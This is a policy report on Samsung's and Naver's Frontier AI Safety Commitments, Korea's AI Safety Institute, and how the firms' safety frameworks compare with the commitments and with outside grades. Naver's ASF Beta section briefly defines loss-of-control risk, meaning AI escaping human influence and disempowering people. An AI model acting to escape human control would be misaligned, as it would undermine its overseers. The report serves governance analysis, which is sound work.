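# Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Korean Signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

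## What did Samsung and Naver promise in Seoul, and what is the Korean institute?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most capable AI systems. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Two of the sixteen are Korean: Samsung Electronics, which makes phones and memory chips, and Naver, which runs the country's best-known search engine and develops its own language models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI. On 27 November 2024, Korea opened a national AI Safety Institute to evaluate and study such risks.

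The Seoul meeting was the second in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and before Paris in February 2025. Some companies had already made safety promises at Bletchley and to the US government. In Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East, China and Korea agreed to the same text, which includes a promise to stop work on a model they cannot make safe enough.

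### What counts as frontier AI

The commitments define "frontier AI" narrowly, as general-purpose AI that can handle many different kinds of task and is at least as capable as "the most advanced models". The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. A program that only sharpens photographs falls outside the definition. Other cases are harder to judge because the most advanced models change from month to month and the signatories fixed no test score, amount of computing power or list of models. In practice, each company decides for itself whether it has a frontier model.

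The commitments refer only to frontier models and systems, so a company whose best model trails the leaders can argue that the detailed duties do not yet apply to it. That argument is weaker against the duty to publish, because all the signatories undertook to produce a framework by a fixed date, and the text does not exempt a company without a frontier model at the time.

### What the companies promised to do

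The first of the text's eight numbered paragraphs commits companies to assess the risks of their models throughout each model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A model can be dangerous before release if, for example, someone steals it. The assessment covers what the model can do, the setting in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse.

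Paragraph II introduces thresholds, on which most of the rest depends. A threshold is a stated level of risk or capability beyond which the company would consider a model intolerable without further safeguards. The company sets its own thresholds, explains how it arrived at them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations and monitors how close a model is to crossing a threshold. It may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a promise to avoid "serious harm" would not be enough, because nobody could test for it.

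Paragraphs III and IV deal with what follows. Suppose a company sets a threshold at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. (The example is hypothetical; the commitments do not prescribe any particular threshold.)

1. The company describes in advance which safeguards it would use to keep the risk below the threshold. These might be changes to the model's behaviour, or tighter security around its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy.
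2. It also writes down the procedure that it will follow if a model reaches or passes the threshold.
3. If that happens, it continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the risk left over after safeguards would stay below the threshold.
4. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last step is the strongest promise in the document and drew the most attention. But it depends on the earlier steps, in which the company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges the remaining risk. If the company writes a vague threshold, the promise to stop is unlikely ever to apply.

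In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks (V). They also promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the firm, and to keep their internal governance under review (VI). They agree to tell the public how they are carrying all this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (VII). They also agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII). On a literal reading, a company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider takes part.

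The signatories also affirmed a list of current good practices alongside the eight paragraphs. These include internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and disloyal staff, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and giving users tools to recognise AI-generated sound and images. The signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly announce the change and give their reasons. That condition applies to Naver, which replaced its first framework in July 2026.

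### Deadline and signatories

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The original signatories appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a press release from the day of signing:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
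- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu.ai

Four more companies joined shortly before the deadline. On 7 February 2025, British officials added their names to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai. That left Samsung and Naver as the only Korean signatories out of twenty.

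Many signatories missed the date. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted twelve companies with published policies, including Naver but not Samsung. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise. On METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight had no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on the phone or appliance itself.

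### Enforcement and the role of governments

The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure. No outside body approves the frameworks or rules on whether a company has followed its own. Instead, the signatories accepted public scrutiny, since others can compare a company's conduct with the thresholds and procedures it has put in writing. Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the British press release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

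That only works if the documents are precise, and so far most are not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Since other companies were already using these better practices, the low median is hard to blame on the state of the science alone. On the day of signing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

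The commitments give a loose role to a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For both Samsung and Naver, this is the Korean government. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by the home government. They should seek input from trusted actors, including the home government, when they define thresholds. They should also share more detailed information that they cannot make public with trusted actors, including the home government or a body that it appoints.

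Each of the three includes the words "as appropriate", but the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. It gives no government the right to demand a model for testing before release. It also does not specify what a company should hand over or at what stage. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines that question.

The commitments do not mention safety institutes by name. The closest reference is to an "appointed body" in paragraph VII, a role that a government could give to its institute. Korea's science minister at the time, Lee Jong-ho, said in the British press release that he hoped companies would "build cooperative networks with the 'AI Safety Institute' in the future", but this was not part of what the companies signed.

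### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the summit, fourteen companies announced a second document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, at a forum in Seoul. It is easy to confuse with the first. Six of the companies were Korean: Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research. The other eight were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cisco joined that August.

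The pledge is broader than the commitments but less strict. Its three themes are safety, innovation and inclusion. Much of the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), available in "The World and Japan" Database, concerns support for start-ups, education, and services for vulnerable groups. It has no thresholds, no promise to halt a dangerous model, and no deadline for publishing a framework. Lee called it a "voluntary commitment" to responsible development and the sharing of benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

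The pledge is more explicit about safety institutes, however. Its members agreed to take account, "where appropriate", of the findings of outside evaluators, which might include a home-government body such as "an AI Safety Institute". They also agreed to strengthen collaboration with networks of such institutes and to share best practices for safety testing and red-teaming. Samsung and Naver joined both documents, so they have accepted in principle that an institute's findings should count, but they have not agreed to submit anything for evaluation.

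Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research joined only the pledge. Its members say they will work "in line with" several international initiatives, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This general statement of support does not make the four firms signatories of the commitments, and they never promised to publish a framework by February 2025.

### The institute

President Yoon Suk-yeol first publicly announced the institute in his opening remarks to the summit on 21 May 2024, the day Samsung and Naver signed. Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* reported that, according to an official in Yoon's office, the government was still discussing where and how to set it up. The official also expected domestic governance to rely partly on safety centres inside private companies, and said SK, Samsung and Naver had already started such initiatives.

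A day later, Lee told a press briefing that the institute would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute belongs to ETRI, a large state-funded research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry"), which is also responsible for AI policy.

The ministry presented its operating plan on 18 October 2024, after studying the British, American and Japanese institutes. Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports that the institute would have offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, and three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. Its goals were to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop safety policy and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. The AI Safety Institute's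 website describes the same structure, with one office for policy and external cooperation, one for evaluation and one for research.

Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, became the institute's first director in November 2024 and still held the post two years later. At the opening he called the institute "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. In Kim Dong-won's interview with him, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), he said that the institute neither permits nor halts model releases, but supplies evidence that companies and the government can use to decide.

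The institute was designed to work with industry from the start. At its opening ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium with it, and The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) names Naver, KT and Kakao among the members. According to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, the partners planned joint research on AI safety frameworks, the kind of document Naver had promised to publish.

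The institute opened with eight ETRI employees and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, while its British counterpart already had about 130. It also remained part of ETRI. In September 2026, the National Assembly member Lee Jeong-heon called for the institute to have legal independence and separate control of its budget and staff, as Kim Dong-won reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026).

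Samsung and Naver signed the commitments 190 days before the institute opened, so it had no part in drafting them. Naver had also already published its first framework, in June 2024. For any framework not yet published, the institute could have advised a company on its thresholds for less than eleven weeks before the Paris deadline.

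## What does Naver's framework require, and how did it change in 2026?

Naver's first safety framework, which it now calls ASF Beta, dates from 17 June 2024. Its second, ASF 2.0, dates from 7 July 2026 and focuses on Naver's services, whereas the first focused on AI systems and their capabilities. ASF Beta sets a schedule for testing the most capable models and bars the deployment of certain dangerous systems. ASF 2.0 contains neither provision and does not make clear whether the old rules still apply.

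### Two categories of risk

ASF Beta (Naver, 2024) divides AI risks into two categories. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems escape human influence and cause "severe disempowerment of the human species", which Naver distinguishes from the effects of today's automation. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to develop biochemical weapons, or otherwise use it contrary to its original purpose. Naver uses a scale to decide when to test for loss of control and a matrix to decide whether to deploy a system that people could misuse.

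Both tools apply to "AI systems", which the Korean version of Naver (2024) defines as including AI models and AI services. ASF Beta therefore already covered services in principle, although most of its detail concerns models.

### The scale for loss-of-control risk

The scale sorts AI into three levels:

- **Hyperscale AI** has no evaluation cycle.
- **Frontier AI** has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist in the next few years. Naver's goal is to evaluate it every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.
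- **Future AI** does not exist yet, and Naver will set its cycle once its capabilities become clear.

Naver does not define a unit of performance. It suggests the amount of computing used in training as an indicator, because larger systems usually perform better.

To illustrate the sixfold rule with invented figures, suppose Naver assesses a frontier model on 1 January, and training it took 1 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The next assessment is due on 1 April.

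1. In February Naver finishes a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is four times the January figure, so the assessment can wait until April.
2. Suppose instead that the February model took 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The ratio is now seven, and Naver should assess the model at once.
3. Or suppose that Naver finishes one model at 3 × 10²⁴ in February and another at 9 × 10²⁴ in March. Each took three times as much computing as the model before it, but the March model took nine times as much as the one Naver assessed in January.

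In the last case, the answer depends on the baseline, which ASF Beta does not specify. If Naver compares each model with the last one it assessed, the March model needs an early review. If it compares each model with its immediate predecessor, neither model does. The first reading makes more sense, because the rule seems intended to limit how far capabilities can grow between reviews.

Steady growth in computing would almost never trigger an early review, because computing would have to grow sixfold every quarter, or 1,296-fold a year (6⁴). The rule matters mainly when a company moves to a much larger generation of models. Computing is also an imperfect proxy for capability, since better data or training methods can improve a model without more computing.

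A bigger weakness is that the scale determines only when to test. According to ASF Beta, the review examines whether loss-of-control risk increases as AI systems advance. Naver doesn't specify a test for this, a result that would count as too dangerous (a "threshold" in the commitments), or what it would do if a system reached that point.

It is also unclear whether the quarterly cycle ever covered Naver's own models. ASF Beta sets no evaluation cycle for hyperscale AI, and in it Naver describes itself as the third company in the world to build a "hyperscale" language model centred on its own country's language. But in Futurium's *AI for people*, a text on a European Commission website, Naver called its main language model, HyperCLOVA X, "a frontier AI". If the hyperscale label determines whether the quarterly cycle applies, the cycle covered none of the models Naver had at the time.

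### The matrix for misuse risk

For misuse, Naver asks two questions about each system. Does it serve a general or a special purpose? And is its need for guardrails, meaning technical or policy measures against harmful use, low or high? The answers lead to one of four actions:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
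| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver said in its press release of 17 June 2024 that it would open a system for developing biochemical materials, for example, only to users with specific qualifications. ASF Beta requires Naver to restrict such special abilities in general-purpose systems.

The "do not deploy" cell is the strictest rule in either of Naver's frameworks, but Naver qualifies it by writing that such cases may arise "in theory". Its press release also described every system with a high need for guardrails, whatever its purpose, as one to withhold until the risks had fallen far enough, which would make the rule a delay rather than a permanent ban.

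Whether a system lands in that cell depends on how Naver judges the need for guardrails. ASF Beta tells teams to work together to estimate the probability of risks over a system's whole life, but it sets no threshold between low and high need. The practical work it cites has little to do with weapons. It lists Korean datasets that Naver applies to HyperCLOVA X, including one for measuring social bias. It also describes a public red-teaming event in April 2024, where participants looked for seven kinds of problem, including disinformation, cyberattacks and discrimination, but not biochemical weapons, the example used in the matrix.

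Decisions move up through the company in three steps. The Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss risks at the working level. A risk management working group then chooses which issues to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision. ASF Beta mentions cooperation with universities and users, but gives no outsider a formal role in this process.

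### What ASF 2.0 introduced

Naver (2026) gives three reasons for the new framework. First, Naver is building AI into its existing services, a strategy it calls "On-Service AI", and the same model can carry different risks in different services. Second, those services increasingly combine several models, some from other companies, so reviewing each model on its own can miss problems that arise from the combination. Third, the AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

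Under ASF 2.0, Naver first classifies the risks of a service in a table of nine cells, each of which pairs a group to protect with a value to protect. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. For example, the risk that a shopping assistant steers customers into bad purchases would belong under users and economic value.

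Naver then uses an impact matrix to decide how much care the service needs. The matrix mainly separates a "special domain", the areas in which the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI, from a general domain for everything else.

| Type of service | What Naver does |
|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | Assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
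| General domain, broad use or high expected impact | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Sets up safety measures, then responds to problems after launch |

Naver then evaluates the service's safety by checking whether it works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. Naver uses the results to decide whether the service meets its "safety standards", but ASF 2.0 does not define those standards or specify what happens to a service that fails. Naver also promises to tell users about its use of AI, to give clear notice where they could mistake generated content for real content, and to collect their complaints.

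A review process called CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations) connects these steps. The original CHEC, from 2022, was an internal consultation in which Naver checked services against its ethics principles. CHEC 2.0 adds safety to the review and covers a service from planning to evaluation after launch.

Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026 to guide the teams that carry out this work. The center is part of the office of the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. ASF 2.0 sets out three layers of oversight. In the first, the teams that run services and develop models apply the framework. In the second, the center and a risk management working group support and train those teams. In the third, the board's risk management committee makes the final decisions. The main improvement over ASF Beta is a permanent safety staff. Naver says the center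 remains independent, but ASF 2.0 doesn't explicitly give it the power to stop a launch.

### One dangerous capability under both frameworks

Suppose Naver wants to put the same hypothetical model, which helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, in a chatbot for the general public. ASF Beta treats this as a general-purpose system with a high need for guardrails. Naver must withhold it until additional measures have reduced the risk, and must keep the dangerous ability out of general use. If Naver instead builds the model into a specialised tool for biochemists, the need for guardrails is still high, and Naver must not deploy it.

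Under ASF 2.0, the danger belongs in the cell for members of society and physical safety. What Naver has to do about it depends on the service. A public chatbot outside the areas of high-impact AI falls in the general domain with broad use, so Naver has to set up suitable safety measures before launch. If the biochemists' tool falls within one of those areas, Naver has to assess its impact before launch and continue to evaluate it afterwards. That is the most demanding requirement in the matrix, and no cell requires Naver to withhold the product. Naver could still decide to do so, since the board has the final say, but it has not promised to.

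The new framework omits loss-of-control risk. Naver writes that the new taxonomy builds on "the misuse risks defined in 'NAVER ASF Beta'", and does not mention the other category. The three-month cycle and the sixfold trigger are also gone. Because the matrix applies to services, it does not cover a powerful model that Naver has trained but not yet built into a service.

Naver bases its case for the change on the services through which people use its AI. Song Dae-seop, its AI safety policy leader, presented ASF 2.0 at a forum in Seoul on 8 July 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports him saying that the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to safely running services that combine various models and reach tens of millions of people. This argument fits Naver's strategy, which *If You Don't Know, Just Ask*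 (Lee, 2026) describes as building on its own services rather than competing with the largest technology companies on general-purpose language models. For such a company, bad advice or a misleading purchase is a more immediate danger than a model that escapes human control.

But these reasons explain only what Naver added. A company can review its services and still test its strongest models every three months, and ASF Beta already included services in its definition of AI systems. Naver's plans also make omitting loss of control harder to justify, because that risk is more relevant to software that acts than to software that only answers. The closing pages of ASF 2.0 describe AI agents that "autonomously reason and act" within limits that users set, and note that Naver is introducing such agents. Naver promises to examine risks "that need to be newly defined", so it could restore the category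 later, but for now its written framework provides less protection against frontier risks than it did in 2024.

### Whether ASF Beta still applies

Naver still hosted ASF Beta on its corporate website in August 2026. The hosted copy lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager, so Naver must have edited it in March 2026 or later. ASF 2.0 has no clause repealing the earlier framework. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (Jung Seung-won, 2026) also describes ASF 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users and services, so the old model tests could be continuing under the new name.

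Most of the evidence suggests that ASF 2.0 has replaced ASF Beta. Lee and Park Seo-rin (2026), in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, both described ASF 2.0 as an updated version of the 2024 framework. Naver's AI safety page presents ASF 2.0 and offers no download of ASF Beta. ASF 2.0 also has its own matrix and chain of oversight, and a team could not easily follow both matrices where they prescribe different actions. Naver could settle the question by stating whether the quarterly cycle and the "do not deploy" rule still apply.

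### What Naver has disclosed about its practice

Naver has described its procedures more often than its results. In November 2024, Naver and five other Korean companies reported on risk management plans and internal governance at a public event, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. The next month, Naver presented the original CHEC and ASF Beta at a United Nations event.

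The first service that Naver publicly linked to the new process is AI Tab, a search assistant that also helps people shop, find places and make reservations. According to Lee, Naver applied CHEC 2.0 at every stage from design to launch in June 2026. The announcement, as Lee reported it, described the review's stages but not its findings. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver's AI Tab Surpasses 10 Million Users* that AI Tab passed 10 million monthly users just over a month after its official launch. Naver also plans a health agent. If the AI Basic Act treats that agent as high-impact, it will move into the special domain and face stricter review than a general search assistant.

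On 16 September 2026 Naver published an AI Safety Progress Report, which Jung described as a collection of cases in which Naver had applied ASF 2.0 to its services. Naver now divides the risks in the nine cells much more finely. In *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, Yoo Seon-hee (2026) counted 110 detailed risk items, which Naver uses from planning until after launch, and reported that Naver combines its own assessments with outside checks. Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reported 10,000 checks. These numbers suggest that ASF 2.0 is more than a statement of principle, but they don't show how often a service failed or what Naver changed as a result.

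If Naver had followed ASF Beta's schedule for a frontier model from June 2024 until July 2026, it would have completed about eight quarterly assessments. Its AI safety page carries no results from them, and none appear to be public. ASF Beta did not promise publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether Naver ran the assessments privately, skipped them, or decided that none of its models counted as frontier AI.

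### Which rules would cover the security model?

Naver's next large model will test both frameworks. On 3 September 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, the group's cloud-computing company, to lead development of an AI model for cybersecurity. Naver is committing 4,000 of its own GPUs, the chips used to train AI, worth about 200 billion won. It will train a defensive model based on HyperCLOVA X from scratch, according to Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*. Its partner LG AI Research will concentrate on attack, with a model that looks for weaknesses and plans intrusions. Naver's model will try to detect and block those intrusions, and both models should improve through repetition. After the project, the partners intend to develop models that can both attack and defend.

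Reports differ on the size. Jang gives about 300 billion parameters by February 2027, while Han (2026), in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive*, describes two models of 700 billion each. Seong Nak-ho, who heads Naver Cloud's work on hyperscale AI, told Jang that concentrated training can bring a much smaller model close to a large one in a single field. He was willing to give up some ability in science and mathematics for strength in cybersecurity. Training compute would be a poor measure of such a model's danger, and under ASF Beta's scale Naver could classify it as hyperscale AI with no evaluation cycle.

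ASF Beta's misuse matrix fits better. A cybersecurity model has a special purpose, so under the matrix Naver would either limit it to authorised users or not deploy it. But Han reports that the consortium will release the model in July 2027 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, modify and use it. Neither special-purpose cell permits such an open release. To stay within ASF Beta, Naver would have to either treat the model as general-purpose, or restrict its dangerous abilities before release and argue that the matrix no longer ruled the release out.

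ASF 2.0 would apply most clearly to the security products that Naver plans to sell. The consortium also wants to try the model in power, finance, telecommunications and defence, where some uses might count as high-impact AI and require an assessment before launch. ASF 2.0 would apply less clearly to the downloadable model, because other people would build the services. It requires the teams that develop models to follow the AI Safety Center's guidance, but its matrix has no cell for a model that Naver gives away. Naver also cannot recall the copies if it discovers a problem after release.

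The project has a separate testing plan. Jang reports that universities and Korea's Financial Security Institute will evaluate the model's performance and safety, and that Naver Cloud also wants outside bodies such as the National Security Research Institute to check it. In Han's account of the briefing, the executives did not connect the model or its release to either version of ASF.

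## What has Samsung published, and do the two firms' documents meet the commitments?

Samsung has published one safety framework, a five-page document about AI that runs on consumer devices. It describes how Samsung tests models for problems such as bias and toxic language, but sets no threshold for severe risk and no rule for stopping a model. Naver's ASF Beta comes closer to meeting the commitments because it has a testing schedule and a "do not deploy" rule, but it has no testable thresholds either.

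### Samsung's framework

Samsung announced its *AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline, though the document itself is undated. It covers on-device AI, such as a phone feature that summarises messages without sending them to a server. Samsung's stated aims are to protect users' privacy, make its AI reliable and reduce the risk of malicious attacks.

The first of the framework's two main processes is data and model governance. Staff plan what a dataset should contain and assess its quality and risks, then monitor the collection, verify the data and register it. Samsung tracks datasets and each model's risks in standard records called data cards and model cards. It also checks models against its principles of fairness, transparency and accountability.

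The second process is safety evaluation and red teaming. Samsung runs public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability, and a red team attacks the model. The work has four phases:

1. **Planning:** Evaluators and developers identify possible threats, then set the goals, scope and resources of the tests.
2. **Analysis and design:** They assess the model's risks, choose suitable benchmarks and reference models, and design hostile tests.
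3. **Evaluation and testing:** They run manual and automated tests, with the red team in an isolated environment. They compare the model with the reference models and send interim reports to the developers.
4. **Operation and maintenance:** After the final report, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one. The evaluators then test again.

Four components support this work: regular checks on models and systems, a secure data platform, technical tools, and internal policies on the use of data and models. The AI Strategy Team runs the framework with other departments and updates its processes when laws change.

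This is a reasonable way to check a consumer product, but it omits central parts of the commitments. Samsung names no category of severe risk. Other companies' frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Samsung's red team looks for ways to attack its models, but the commitments also cover the harm people could do with a model's help.

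Samsung also sets no thresholds, and comparing its models with reference models cannot replace them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Samsung model gives dangerous advice in 4% of tests and the reference model does so in 6%. The comparison shows that Samsung's model is safer, but not whether 4% is tolerable.

Samsung also doesn't specify when developers must stop developing or deploying a model. They may choose "a more safe model to deploy", so they could presumably drop a dangerous one.

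### Samsung's later disclosures

Samsung updated its AI ethics page, *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, on 26 June 2026. The page describes an AI Governance Council, which includes the AI Strategy Team, the research division and the compliance team. The council supports and oversees AI development and reports important issues to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive.

Under Samsung's earlier *AI Ethics Principles*, an AI Ethics Council reported to a committee of the board. The 2026 page no longer mentions a board committee. A chief executive can act quickly on a safety problem but also answers for the products' commercial success, a pressure that affects a board committee less.

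Samsung also describes "safety diagnostic processes" for generative AI, which cover user-induced malfunctions, misuse of a model's output, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and "dangerous information". Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, also raised misuse at the Seoul summit, saying that the world must discuss how to minimise it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*. Dangerous information could include instructions for making a weapon, so the diagnostics may cover more of the severe risks than the framework does. But the ethics page gives no test for dangerous information and no threshold at which Samsung would act.

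The page also reports that Samsung's home appliance business holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Korean Standards Association granted it after reviewing how the business handles security, fairness, transparency and data quality. This outside check covers only that division's management of AI, not Samsung's phones. Neither the framework nor the ethics page names a Samsung model or gives a test result for one.

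Samsung writes on the same page that it "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing its safety framework. It does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it also signed, so it is unclear whether Samsung considers them fulfilled too. Linking the framework to the pledge is odd, because only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments required one. METR more plausibly describes Samsung's document as a response to those commitments.

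### The three documents against the commitments

The quotations below come from Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (ASF Beta, 2024) and *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), and from Samsung's framework. The numerals refer to paragraphs of the commitments.

| Commitment | ASF Beta | ASF 2.0 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (I) | **Partly.** Frontier AI: "Every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x" | **Partly.** High-impact services: "Conduct a pre-launch impact assessment" | **Partly.** "Each AI model undergoes a safety assessment", but not for severe risks |
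| Thresholds (II) | **No.** Only a "low" or "high" need for guardrails | **No.** Undefined "safety standards" | **No.** Evaluators "compare it with reference models" |
| Response when a threshold is approached (III, IV) | **Partly.** "Withhold deployment until additional safety measures are taken" | **Weak.** "Establish safety measures suited to the service context in advance" | **Weak.** "Possible mitigation plans, such as retraining models" |
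| Refusal to deploy (IV) | **Yes, in one case.** "Do not deploy AI systems" | **No rule.** The board is "the final decision-making body" | **No rule.** Developers may select "a more safe model to deploy" |
| Governance (VI) | **Yes.** The board or its committee "makes the final decisions" | **Yes.** "Three-layer management and oversight system" | **Partly.** "An operational team to monitor and manage" the framework |
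| Transparency (VII) | **Partly.** Naver shares parts of its safety research, but promises no test results | **Partly.** "We regularly share our AI Safety activities and outcomes" | **Weak.** "Interim reports are issued to AI development teams" |
| Outside evaluation (I, VIII) | **Partly.** A public "Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge" | **Partly.** "Advice from independent external experts in AI Safety evaluations" | **None.** Planning is by "internal review with AI model and system developers" |

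None of the three documents has thresholds that an outsider could test, which weakens the other entries. ASF Beta's refusal covers only deployment, while the commitments also cover development.

ASF 2.0 is better than ASF Beta on outside involvement and reporting. But Naver does not name the outside experts or promise to publish their advice, and their role is only to advise. Counting Samsung's ethics page would strengthen the company's entry for governance, but the page does not set a risk threshold or commit Samsung to refusing to develop or deploy a model if its risks are too high.

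The signatories' basic duty, in AGORA's copy of the text, was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. Naver met that duty with ASF Beta almost eight months early, although the content fell short of what the detailed paragraphs require. Samsung published a document in the month of the deadline, but it did not focus on severe risks, so Samsung did not meet the duty. Naver's ASF 2.0 would also be hard to count as such a framework on its own, because it does not treat catastrophic harm separately.

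### How outsiders have assessed the two firms

METR compared twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements in December 2025. It recorded whether each element was present, not how good it was. Naver, judged on ASF Beta, had five:

- safeguards for deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- a schedule for evaluations
- accountability
- a plan for updates

That was as many as Nvidia and one more than Cohere. Naver lacked capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. It was also the only one of the twelve with no measures to protect model weights from theft. If METR judged ASF 2.0 alone, Naver would probably also lose credit for conditions for halting deployment.

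METR did not include Samsung in the comparison, but mentioned it and IBM in a footnote on companies with "similar documents". This is probably because METR compares policies for severe risks from the most advanced models.

Researchers at SaferAI used a more demanding method in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the same twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver came eleventh, ahead of Cohere.

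| Area | Naver | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 7% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 18% | 20% | 49% |
| **Overall** | **10%** | **18%** | **34%** |

Naver scored 90% on two criteria. It tied with OpenAI for the highest score on having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and came second to Anthropic on the frequency of its evaluations. But it scored 10% for a policy of pausing development when controls fall short, 3% for setting a risk tolerance (the most risk it would accept), and zero for both its measures against model theft and its sharing of evaluation results.

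These grades also apply to ASF Beta. ASF 2.0 keeps the board's role but drops the quarterly schedule behind the other high score. A new grading of ASF 2.0 could therefore lower Naver's score in one of its best areas, while its new AI Safety Center might raise its governance score.

The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, and even Anthropic, which scored highest, received only 34%. The researchers judged only what each framework contained, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. A low score for Naver is therefore evidence that its public framework is thin, but not necessarily that its internal work is careless.

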